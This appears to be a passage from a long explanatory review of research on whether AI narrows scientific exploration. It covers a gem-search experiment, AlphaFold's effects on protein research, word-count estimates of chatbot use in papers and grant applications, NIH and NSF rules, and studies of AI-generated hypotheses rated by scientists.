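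Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in an experiment, described in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. The name refers to the story of someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see. In the experiment, groups of five players faced five mountains. Each mountain hid one gem, with a 60% chance of a topaz, 20% of a ruby and 20% of a diamond. Players took turns to choose a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and chose again. They earned the value of their gem each time, even if others had chosen the same mountain. In some rounds, the players learned at the start what one of the mountains contained.

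In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, and an unknown mountain was worth 4 on average. If the players know where a ruby is, a player who takes it twice earns 12. A player who explores alone earns an average of 4 from the first choice. On the second choice, that player takes a diamond if they found one and the ruby otherwise. This adds an average of 7, for a total of 11. Taking the ruby is therefore better for each player, but it isn't best for the group.

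| What the players do | Expected total for the group |
|---|---|
| No gem revealed, and everyone explores a different mountain | 64.9 |
| Ruby revealed, and everyone takes it both times | 60.0 |
| Ruby revealed, and four explore while one takes it | 66.8 |

The information would help if most of the group kept exploring, but it does harm because each player would rather take the ruby and let someone else look for a diamond.

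The experiment had 180 participants, mostly students, who played 720 rounds. When the players knew where a ruby was, the groups earned about 5% less than with no information. The share of unknown mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and their chance of finding a diamond, when there was one, fell by 56%. Learning the location of a topaz made no significant difference, and learning the location of a diamond raised earnings a lot. The theory predicts that players who care only about their own expected earnings will never explore once they know where a ruby is, so the players were more adventurous than predicted.

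Competition weakened the effect. When no more than three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings but still reduced exploration by about 20 points. When only one player could profit, revealing a ruby had no significant effect. This supports Kitcher's idea that rivalry encourages scientists to spread out. Real science lies somewhere in between, because scientists also get credit for coming second. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as the first projects.

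They found a similar pattern in research on the genes behind diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a major breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely afterwards, and came 2.8 years later on average, than if all the early candidates had looked weak. In 1982, for example, researchers connected Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, with a gene called APOA1. They kept studying that gene and didn't identify the real cause, mutations in a gene called ABCA1, until 1999.

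Diseases with a promising early gene could differ from the others in many ways, so the team also used a partly accidental difference between them. Scientists tend to start with human genes that mice share, because these are cheaper to study, and it is largely luck whether those genes turn out to be promising for a given disease. This analysis gave the same result.

The game and the gene study show that knowing about one fairly good option can make a community search less. Neither involved AI, but AI could have the same effect if it makes a decent result in a data-rich field almost certain. This is an analogy, which the experiment didn't test.

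### What biologists studied after AlphaFold

AlphaFold provides a more direct test, because it suddenly gave scientists information about proteins they had neglected. Since the 1970s, researchers had worked out the structures of about 130,000 different proteins by experiment, often for $100,000 or more each. AlphaFold's developers trained it on such structures and in July 2021 released predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins. The predictions added little for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but they were new information for the rest.

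Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used this difference to study 546,646 proteins. They compared the roughly 8% that had an experimental structure with the rest, counting papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024 but excluding papers that reported structures. Before AlphaFold, research on the two groups grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect.

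These are relative changes. Suppose that papers about a solved protein rise from 100 to 110, and papers about an unsolved one rise from 10 to 13.2. The unsolved protein's papers grew by 32% and the solved protein's by 10%, which is a relative increase of 20% for the unsolved protein, but the solved protein still gained about three times as many papers. In the real data, solved proteins started with nine to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones.

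Several checks suggest that AlphaFold caused the shift. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely than papers about solved ones to cite AlphaFold's main publications. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if scientists knew the structure of a distant relative, the shift was smaller but still 7% to 17%. They found no similar change in early drug research, although their estimates were imprecise. They suggest scientists may first need to learn what these proteins do. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2, the version discussed here, were 9.3% more likely to publish research related to disease.

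Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the same release and found that research narrowed. They compared how often laboratories added experimental structures to the public archive for proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence and for those it predicts poorly. For a protein with a confident prediction along its whole length, the rate of new structures rose by 41%. All of the increase came from further work on proteins already in the archive, where the rate rose by 64%. When laboratories solved a protein for the first time, it tended to be a close relative of one already solved. Structures from new protein families, or with new kinds of fold, became rarer.

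The two studies measure different activities. A biologist who wants to know what a neglected protein does can start from AlphaFold's prediction and publish a paper about its function, which Hill and Stein would count as broader research. But the prediction also gives biologists less reason to work for months on the protein's first experimental structure. A laboratory may learn more by using a prediction to study how a familiar protein changes shape or binds to a drug, which Mohnen and Gans would count as closer to existing knowledge. AlphaFold thus seems to have led biologists to study a wider range of proteins while measuring the structures of fewer kinds.

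The widening is hard to explain if AI always draws scientists to the topics with the most data. A model that works only on well-studied cases gives scientists a reason to keep studying them. But AlphaFold makes useful predictions about many proteins that no one has examined in a laboratory, which made it easier for scientists to move beyond the well-studied ones. The data explanation is therefore more convincing for the older methods that dominate the 41 million papers than for AI in general.

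### Gathering new kinds of data

Hao and colleagues want AI that extends what scientists can observe and test, possibly through automated laboratories, so that researchers collect data where there is little instead of analysing existing data more efficiently. They don't propose that scientists use less AI. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* adds that policymakers should reward research in areas with little data.

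Nobody has tested this remedy directly. Hao and colleagues argue from history that major discoveries have usually followed new ways of observing nature. AlphaFold offers some indirect support, because biologists turned to neglected proteins once they had information about them. But it supplied predictions, not measurements, and it covered nearly all the proteins in the study at once. The gem experiment suggests that this breadth matters, since revealing one fairly good option made the groups explore less. An automated laboratory that produced more data on one promising material could also reduce exploration.

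Cheaper experiments won't necessarily produce broader data either. After AlphaFold made some experiments easier, laboratories did more of them on familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans explain this partly by the fact that a laboratory that pays to find the structure of a very unusual protein receives only a small part of its value, even though the structure could improve every future prediction system. Funders would therefore have to pay specifically for unfamiliar data.

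One precedent is the Protein Structure Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health ran from 2000 to 2017. It chose proteins from large families in which no one had yet solved a structure. Fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins yielded structures in the public archive, at roughly $66,000 to $138,000 each. AlphaFold was later trained on that archive, although it is unknown how much these structures improved its predictions.

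## Papers and grant applications since ChatGPT

Most of the AI in the papers Hao and colleagues studied was older software for finding patterns in data. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many scientists now use it or a similar language model to help write. Three teams have since measured what changed. One followed authors before and after they seemed to start using a language model, one followed whole fields for a decade, and one compared grant applications by the same scientist. Their results differ, largely because they measured different things.

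### Estimating AI use from word counts

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) both use word counts to infer whether an abstract was written with a chatbot. Both teams had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. In grant abstracts, GPT-3.5 used words such as "crucial", "intricate" and "pivotal" more often than people did, and "work", "help" and "develop" less often.

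Suppose that "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new batch of abstracts, the share of AI-modified sentences, α, follows from:

1% × (1 − α) + 11% × α = 3%, so α = 20%

The real method uses a large set of words at once and picks the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

The estimate covers only the wording of the abstract. The α will be near zero for a scientist who asks a chatbot for a research idea and writes it up alone, but may be high for one who has an original idea and asks a chatbot to polish the English. The words that signal AI use also change. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, a study of 2.5 million full papers by Ron Bekkerman and colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, reports that "delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply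 in 2025. Bekkerman's team attributes the fall to newer models and to public awareness of the word. A detector based on GPT-3.5 therefore probably misses more AI text each year.

### More preprints and less familiar references

Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The team counted authors as AI users from their first abstract with clear signs of AI, and compared their output before and after that date with the output of similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs. Users' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN relative to non-users.

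Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, between 43% and 89% depending on the collection. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries had gains between 24% and 46%. Names are a rough guide to first language, but one would expect this pattern if the main benefit is help with writing English.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. One problem is that authors count as AI users only if they post a preprint. A scientist who finishes a long project and posts three papers in quick succession has three chances of being flagged just as a productive period begins, whether or not AI contributed to it.

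The team also tested whether chatbots steer everyone towards the same famous papers. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, so the team used records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare readers who came through Bing with those who came through Google. After the change, Bing users opened books at a 26% higher rate relative to Google users, and the papers they read were slightly newer and had fewer citations. Authors who started using AI similarly became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2% fewer citations.

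These results are good evidence against the fear that AI sends scientists back to the classics. Part of the difference in citations, though, may exist because younger papers have had less time to collect them. The results are also weak evidence about collective diversity, since a chatbot could recommend the same little-known book to everyone.

More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers without signs of AI use, but a worse chance for papers with them. Polished prose is therefore becoming a poor guide to quality, and Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will rely more on an author's reputation and institution. That would favour established scientists even if ideas stayed as varied as before.

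### Whole fields before and after 2022

Bekkerman's team looked at whole fields, including papers whose authors never used AI. They took papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and measured how different two randomly chosen papers are, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This compares the share of each paper that each word makes up, and it builds on entropy, the measure of how evenly things are spread that Hao and colleagues used:

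distance = √(entropy of the two papers mixed together − average entropy of the two papers)

Suppose that half the words in one tiny paper are "neuron" and half are "mouse", while another paper is half "mouse" and half "diet". Each has an entropy of 1. Mixed together, they are 25% "neuron", 50% "mouse" and 25% "diet", which has an entropy of 1.5. The distance between them is √(1.5 − 1), or 0.71. Distances range from 0 for identical papers to 1 for papers with no words in common.

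The team calculated this for all words and for scientific terms only. Two random papers share so few terms that the average distance is about 0.98, and small changes can matter. The table shows the change per year in thousandths, with a minus sign where papers became more alike. For health and life sciences, the figures for scientific terms exclude 105 standard phrases that the team judged to be about a paper's format.

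| Field | All words, to 2022 | All words, after 2022 | Scientific terms, to 2022 | Scientific terms, after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −3.29 | −2.47 | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.64 | +0.38 | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −1.05 | +0.32 | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −1.18 | −4.96 | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −1.25 | −5.66 | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Physics and mathematics barely changed. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, but that trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly. Bekkerman's team attributes it to the field's shift towards studying AI. "Large language models" was not among the 1,000 most common terms in 2015 and ranked 21st in 2025. "Deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th. This is a real loss of variety, but it comes from computer scientists choosing to study AI rather than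 from chatbots making their ideas more similar.

The team found that a large portion of the similarity between health and life sciences papers came from format. Measured by all words, these papers became more alike more than four times as fast after 2022, which seems to confirm the fears about AI. But biomedical papers increasingly contain the same statements about licensing, data availability, competing interests and who did what. If two papers share only identical boilerplate that makes up 3% of each, the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.985, which is nearly as large as the fall in computer science over the whole decade.

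Removing the 105 phrases eliminated most of the decline. The remaining decline is still faster than before 2022, but the difference is too small and uncertain to count as a clear change. In health sciences, one test favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, but that result disappeared without the 2025 data. The team thinks the remaining decline is probably due to boilerplate they missed. The list of removed phrases also includes "study design" and "statistical analysis", so deleting them could hide some of the evidence if chatbots were leading medical researchers to the same designs.

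The average distance between random papers is also insensitive to crowding in a small part of a field. Suppose that 1% of a field's papers crowd into one topic, so that the average distance between them falls from 0.98 to 0.80. Only one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two of those papers, so the field's average would fall by about 0.00002. That average ordinarily varies by at least 0.0003 from year to year. The study is therefore good evidence that whole fields have not narrowed dramatically since ChatGPT, but it could easily miss crowding on a smaller scale.

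### Grant applications by the same scientist

Grants come before papers and help determine which research happens. Rejected applications are normally secret, but two large US research universities gave Qian and colleagues all of theirs, about 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team added the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards. All had start dates from 2021 to 2025.

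Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023 in both grant applications and awards. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI-modified text and one with roughly 10% to 15%.

Qian and colleagues mainly asked whether abstracts with more AI text are closer to what an agency already funds. They turned each abstract into an embedding and calculated its average cosine distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the abstracts within each year from 0 to 100. This rank is the abstract's semantic distinctiveness, and a high rank means the abstract is unusual for that agency.

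Scientists who use AI may work on different subjects from those who don't, so the team compared each investigator's grants with one another, controlling for year, field and amount of money. For example, they checked whether someone who usually ranks around 70 ranks lower when their abstract shows more AI use.

They do. The table compares an abstract at the 25th percentile of AI use with one at the 75th.

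| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness rank of awards | About 5 points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Chance that an application succeeds | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from an award | No clear difference | About 5% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Distinctiveness was also lower among the confidential applications at both agencies, so the pattern appears before reviewers choose which to fund. But applications with more AI text differed no more from the investigator's earlier proposals. Scientists seem to have kept to their usual subjects while describing projects more similar to the agency's recent awards.

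For an NIH applicant who would otherwise succeed one time in five, an extra 4 percentage points would mean roughly one more grant for every 25 applications. That is a strong reason to use AI, regardless of its effect on the variety of research.

The contrast between the agencies is less certain than it appears in the table. The sample of NSF applications is small, and the margin of error includes a gain in success as large as NIH's. The difference in papers is more certain because it is based on tens of thousands of awards. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may favour incremental projects that reliably produce papers, but they stress that this is speculation. They could count papers for only the first year or two of each grant, which is early to judge how influential the work will be.

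The NIH gains appear only when the team compares awards held by the same investigator. In a simple comparison across awards, those with more AI text led to fewer papers. That could happen if less established scientists use AI more, which would hide a benefit to each of them. But the within-investigator result depends on people with more than one award, who make up only about a fifth of the NIH investigators in the public data.

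### Whether the ideas or only the words are more alike

Qian and colleagues tested whether AI had made the abstracts sound alike while the projects stayed as varied as before. They used 6,000 abstracts from 2021 for each agency. GPT-3.5 had reduced each one to bullet points and expanded these into a new abstract, which changed the style but kept the science. On average, the original and rewritten versions were almost exactly the same distance from the previous year's awards.

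Rewriting whole abstracts is a strong test of whether polishing alone explains the result. Among awards, the estimated link with AI use implies that an abstract made up entirely of AI text would rank about 18 points lower at NSF, and 24 points lower at NIH, than one with none. If style were responsible, the rewriting should have moved abstracts noticeably closer to the centre.

But the test doesn't cover every way of using a chatbot. An applicant might ask for help making a proposal more appealing to NIH reviewers, and the chatbot might add a paragraph on possible treatments and cut one on an odd side experiment. The abstract would then become more similar to those of recent awards because its content had changed, even if the laboratory later did the same work.

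The result also depends on the model used to detect AI writing. When Qian and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with versions of Claude and Llama, the results were broadly similar, but with Google's Gemini the link between AI use and distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They point out that this Gemini model was released well after many of the applicants had written their abstracts, so GPT-3.5 is a better match. That is reasonable, but the Gemini result still makes the finding less secure than the agreement between four datasets suggests.

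### Why the grant study doesn't prove cause

Comparing scientists with themselves controls for lasting differences between people, such as talent or a taste for risk, but not for differences between one person's projects. An investigator may use ChatGPT to write a routine follow-up proposal quickly, and write a bold one by hand because it matters more to them. The AI-assisted proposal would then be less distinctive even if ChatGPT had no effect on its content. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and describe their results as correlations.

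The measure can also rank a copied project as more distinctive than a new idea. Suppose an agency funded 99 cancer projects last year and one on snake venom. A new application that copies the venom project is at a distance of 0.5 from each cancer project and 0 from the original, an average of about 0.50. A new idea about cancer is at a distance of 0.2 from each of the other cancer projects and 0.5 from the venom one, an average of about 0.20. Comparing scientists with themselves reduces this problem, since most stay in one area, but the rank still measures how typical a subject is for the agency more than how original the project is.

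The study shows that, for the same investigator, more AI text goes with a position closer to the centre. If AI causes that shift, an agency's portfolio would narrow as more applicants used it. The ranks cannot show whether an agency's awards as a whole have become more alike, because by definition they average about 50 every year.

### What the agencies have done

The two agencies have focused more on honesty and workload than on variety. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages applicants to say whether and how they used generative AI, and holds them responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. It bars reviewers from uploading applications to AI tools that NSF hasn't approved, because the contents could become public. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, NSF later extended its definition of research misconduct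 to cover fabrication, falsification or plagiarism using AI tools, for awards made from 8 December 2025.

NIH went further in July 2025, after finding evidence that AI had allowed some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Under its notice (NIH, 2025), the agency doesn't consider an application the applicant's original idea if AI has "substantially developed" it or any section of it. If NIH detects this after an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation and may also withhold money or end the grant. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) explains that applicants may still use AI for limited tasks, but reviewers may not use it to write their critiques.

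The same notice limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, and Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) adds that an application with several principal investigators counts towards the limit of each. Scientists can be co-investigators on any number of applications, and most training and conference grants are exempt. The cap was still in force in June 2026, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. NIH has also proposed a cap on how many research project grants one scientist can hold at once, and responded to comments on the proposal in August in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). Later rules may use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", a change NIH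 announced in October 2026 in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) to comply with an executive order.

Almost all the applications that Qian and colleagues studied predate the NIH rule, so their data can't show its effects. The rule will probably reduce the number of applications more than it increases their variety, because 100 investigators could each submit six proposals built on the same chatbot's suggestions and stay within the limit.

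The originality rule addresses the problem more directly but is hard to enforce. Detectors that rely on word counts can pick up AI's wording but not the source of an idea. A scientist who takes a project from a chatbot and describes it in their own words would pass, while one who uses AI to polish the description of an original idea might not. If the gains that Kusumegi and colleagues measured come from help with English, the second group includes many people who write in a foreign language.

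### How funders could monitor variety

Qian and colleagues suggest that their findings could inform disclosure rules, reviewer training, and ways to protect risky research. An agency would first have to track the variety of its own portfolio to know whether such protection is necessary. It can do this better than outside researchers because it holds every application, including the rejected ones. If awards have become less varied but applications have not, the narrowing comes from how reviewers choose. Changing the review process will help less if the applications themselves have become more alike.

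This takes more than one number. The table compares three invented portfolios of ten awards each, with a distance of 1 between projects in unrelated areas.

| Portfolio | Average distance between all pairs | Average distance to the nearest other award |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated projects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five unrelated topics, with two nearly identical projects on each | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Nine related projects and one unrelated project | 0.60 | 0.55 |

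In the second portfolio, half of the projects are near-duplicates. The average distance between pairs falls by only a tenth, but the distance to the nearest award clearly shows the duplication. In the third, most of the money has gone to one area, which the average distance between pairs shows more clearly. An agency that tracked both measures every year, using the same embedding model and removing standard text first, could spot either kind of narrowing. Neither measure would detect a change in what scientists predict, such as fewer hypotheses that an effect is absent.

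If variety did fall, an agency could set aside a small share of its budget for good applications that are far from its recent awards, much as Kitcher's community gains from keeping a few chemists on the less popular method. Reviewers would still have to judge the quality of those applications. The agency would also need to be careful about scoring individual applicants on distance, because they could ask a chatbot to make an ordinary project look unusual.

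## Thousands of scientists judge hypotheses written by AI

Word counts can suggest that a scientist used a chatbot to write a grant application, but not that the chatbot supplied the idea. Other researchers have studied AI's ideas directly by having experts judge research proposals written by language models. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 specialists in language technology to write one idea each on a topic such as bias or factual errors in language models. A system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model put all the ideas into the same style. Experts who didn't know the source of each idea rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the specialists' ideas 4.84.

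The specialists probably weren't at their best, since most thought of their idea during the study and, on average, placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. But the AI system often repeated itself, which the reviewers couldn't see. It wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates, even though they had shown the model its earlier titles and told it not to repeat them. If 20 laboratories each drew one idea at random from 200 equally likely ones, there would be a 63% chance that at least two would draw the same idea and could each sincerely call it novel.

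In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed blind.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
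| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. They also ended lower, but with so few projects that difference could be chance. Part of the fall may also be chance, because unusually high first scores tend to drop, and these 24 AI ideas had started about half a point above the first study's average for AI ideas on expected effectiveness. Still, the AI ideas no longer led once they had been carried out.

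*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time reportedly fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined those answers and found that they did not. They also objected that the study had used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. Suppose answers to unrelated requests have an average similarity of 0.1, but any two sensible metaphors about time would score 0.6 because they share a subject. If the models' metaphors score 0.7, only 0.1 of that similarity needs a special explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some excess similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and that changing the prompt reduced it.

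People who work with AI also produce somewhat more similar results. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of creative work and found a small homogenising effect. A shorter version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted result would be more like the others than 63% of unassisted results are. The effect was larger when the task restricted what people could suggest. This may matter for science, because a hypothesis has to answer a particular question.

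### A survey built on scientists' own papers

James Evans and his colleagues in Chicago put the question to working scientists in other fields. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses from each paper and summarized the "puzzle", the question behind the paper, with some background. The team then gave only this summary to 26 language models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.

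The team invited 112,101 authors to judge the results. Of these, 6,749 took part and 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings. Each author saw five AI hypotheses based on their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated how likely they would be to study each one, from 1 to 7. Before starting, they had to pass a short test on what the criteria meant.

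Fewer than one in 20 of the invited authors gave usable answers. Those who did resembled the others in career length, publications, citations and previous research involving AI, but the team couldn't check whether their opinions of AI differed. The five hypotheses weren't typical, because the team chose ones that differed clearly from each other to make them easier to judge.

The comparison would be invalid if the puzzle gave away the authors' answer. To prevent this, Bao and colleagues had another model reword 1,000 human hypotheses in 20 ways each, and found that 95% of the rewordings had a cosine similarity to the original above 0.82. They then discarded any puzzle and background containing a sentence that scored above 0.82 against the authors' hypotheses. Two people checked 300 of the remaining cases for clues to the direction of the authors' hypotheses. One found no clues in 92% of cases,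 and the other found none in 82%. Nearly all the disputed puzzles asked how to achieve a goal, such as clearing the tumour cells that survive chemotherapy, which reveals that the authors hope something will work but not what it is.

A model might also have seen the paper in training. The team left out arXiv, whose papers are standard training material. It also compared 8,000 of the preprints it used with a sample from Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found no real matches. But the sample held about 10 billion of Dolma's three trillion word fragments, and companies don't publish the training data for their closed models, so some models may still have seen some of the papers.

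### More variety from reasoning models

Of the 26 models, 19 were chat models, such as GPT-4o, which answer without working through intermediate steps. They tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The other seven were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and their hypotheses were more varied. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and those of the human authors.

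To compare papers on different subjects, the team subtracted the embedding of each puzzle from the embedding of its hypothesis. If a puzzle is at (4, 3) and its hypothesis is at (5, 5), the difference is (1, 2), which describes how the hypothesis differs from the puzzle. The real differences contain hundreds of numbers, so the team reduced each one to two or three, then measured how widely the differences spread. In one version, the spread was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for chat models. Other embeddings and reduction methods gave the same ranking.

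The finding that reasoning models are more varied than chat models is therefore fairly secure, but there is weaker support for the finding that they are as varied as people. With only seven reasoning models, the test could have missed a small but real difference. Bao and colleagues ran extra tests to support three other findings of no difference, but not this one.

The measure is also limited to how much a model's answers vary from one paper to the next. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so the survey doesn't show whether many scientists who asked o3 about the same puzzle would get different hypotheses, which is the question that matters most for collective diversity.

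### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

Bao and colleagues counted substantive null hypotheses, where the researcher expects no effect. These are rarer than the formal null hypothesis in every statistical test, which assumes no effect and which researchers usually hope to reject. In one example, the question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because hostility between parties comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility, while the reasoning model o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

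Human authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. The table shows some results from a random sample of 10,000 papers, where the human rate was slightly higher than 0.8%.

| Source | Papers with a null hypothesis, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
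| o3 (reasoning) | 2 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1 |

The reasoning models proposed the most varied hypotheses but almost no null hypotheses. The diversity score relies on embeddings, which barely separate a claim from its denial, so a model could stop proposing null hypotheses and its score would hardly change.

A computer program identified the nulls, with an accuracy of 99.5% in testing. Human nulls are so rare that five mistakes in every 1,000 papers could account for most of them. But for some models the program flagged only one or two nulls in 10,000 papers, so it can't be wrongly flagging many hypotheses like these.

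The models did no better when they were given the paper's introduction or could search the web. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. A likely reason is that journals publish mostly positive findings, so models learn from a literature with few nulls. Training models to please users may also contribute. Two small models proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls after such fine-tuning, although a third proposed 3% more.

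The instructions may also have discouraged nulls, because they specified "publishable" hypotheses and null results are hard to publish. The filter against leaks could have had a similar effect. The puzzle "Does this drug shrink tumours?" leaves room for the answer no, but the filter would tend to remove it because it closely resembles the hypothesis that the drug shrinks them. "How does this drug affect tumours?" is more likely to pass the filter, and it assumes that there is an effect.

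The authors also had information that the models didn't. They may have run a pilot experiment and found no effect. Some may have written their hypothesis after the main results came in, a common practice that researchers rarely admit to, so their null hypothesis described a result they already had. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that no input could give a model all of the authors' knowledge. The gap in null hypotheses is real, but it doesn't measure how well people and models would predict an absent effect from the same information.

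Null hypotheses are rare but valuable. If a whole field believes that a treatment works, a team that hypothesizes it doesn't may save the others years of effort. A community that took all its hypotheses from o3 would propose about two null hypotheses in every 10,000 papers, instead of about 100.

### AI as a judge of ideas

Many systems that generate research ideas also use a language model to choose the best ones. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best AI judge agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

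Bao and colleagues gave three AI judges the same hypotheses and rating scale as the scientists. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores for novelty, feasibility or probability. At 0.35, the judge's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The AI judges gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale, while scientists often gave very low scores. Telling the judges to use the extremes barely helped.

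Part of the disagreement may come from the scientists. Only a paper's author rated its hypotheses, so nobody knows how closely a second expert would have agreed. The experience of Si and colleagues suggests that agreement might have been low.

The AI judges also rated AI's hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The judges could be biased towards text like their own, but there are other explanations. The experts in the 2024 study also found AI ideas more novel, without knowing who wrote them. And the judges had to rate novelty relative to the background, which came from the authors' introduction. Authors write introductions to lead up to their hypothesis, so it will seem less surprising than one from elsewhere. The scientists in the survey never rated the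 human hypotheses for novelty, so we can't compare the judges' ratings with theirs.

Other evidence suggests that AI handles novelty poorly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI-written paper reviews focus too much on technical validity and cover novelty less than experts' reviews do.

### Learning what scientists prefer

Bao and colleagues also used the ratings to train a better judge. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs, such as "this scientist found hypothesis A more novel than hypothesis B", and trained a language model called Qwen3-14B to predict the preferences. The result is a reward model, which gives each hypothesis a score. The scores are linked to preferences by the Bradley–Terry formula:

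chance that the scientist prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a scientist prefers A is 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the scores so that the hypotheses scientists preferred get higher ones. It can also require a wider gap between two scores when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

On pairs of hypotheses it hadn't seen, the version for biology predicted the scientist's choice 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. General-purpose AI judges matched the scientist's choice between 53% and 61% of the time when asked to choose directly, and their choices changed when the team reworded the question.

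The team points out that its reward models beat the 61% agreement between independent reviewers of conference papers. That comparison favors the models, which judged short hypotheses and had the scientist's own hypotheses to work from. The reviewers judged finished papers, largely in computer science, without being told what the other reviewers thought. A version of the reward model trained on all four fields also fell short of 61% for feasibility in biology, where it reached only 57%.

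A reward model like this could remove weak ideas from a long list, a task the other judges did badly. It would also reproduce the current taste of the scientists who trained it, and Bao and colleagues expect it to need retraining as fields change.

### The trend in 39 million papers

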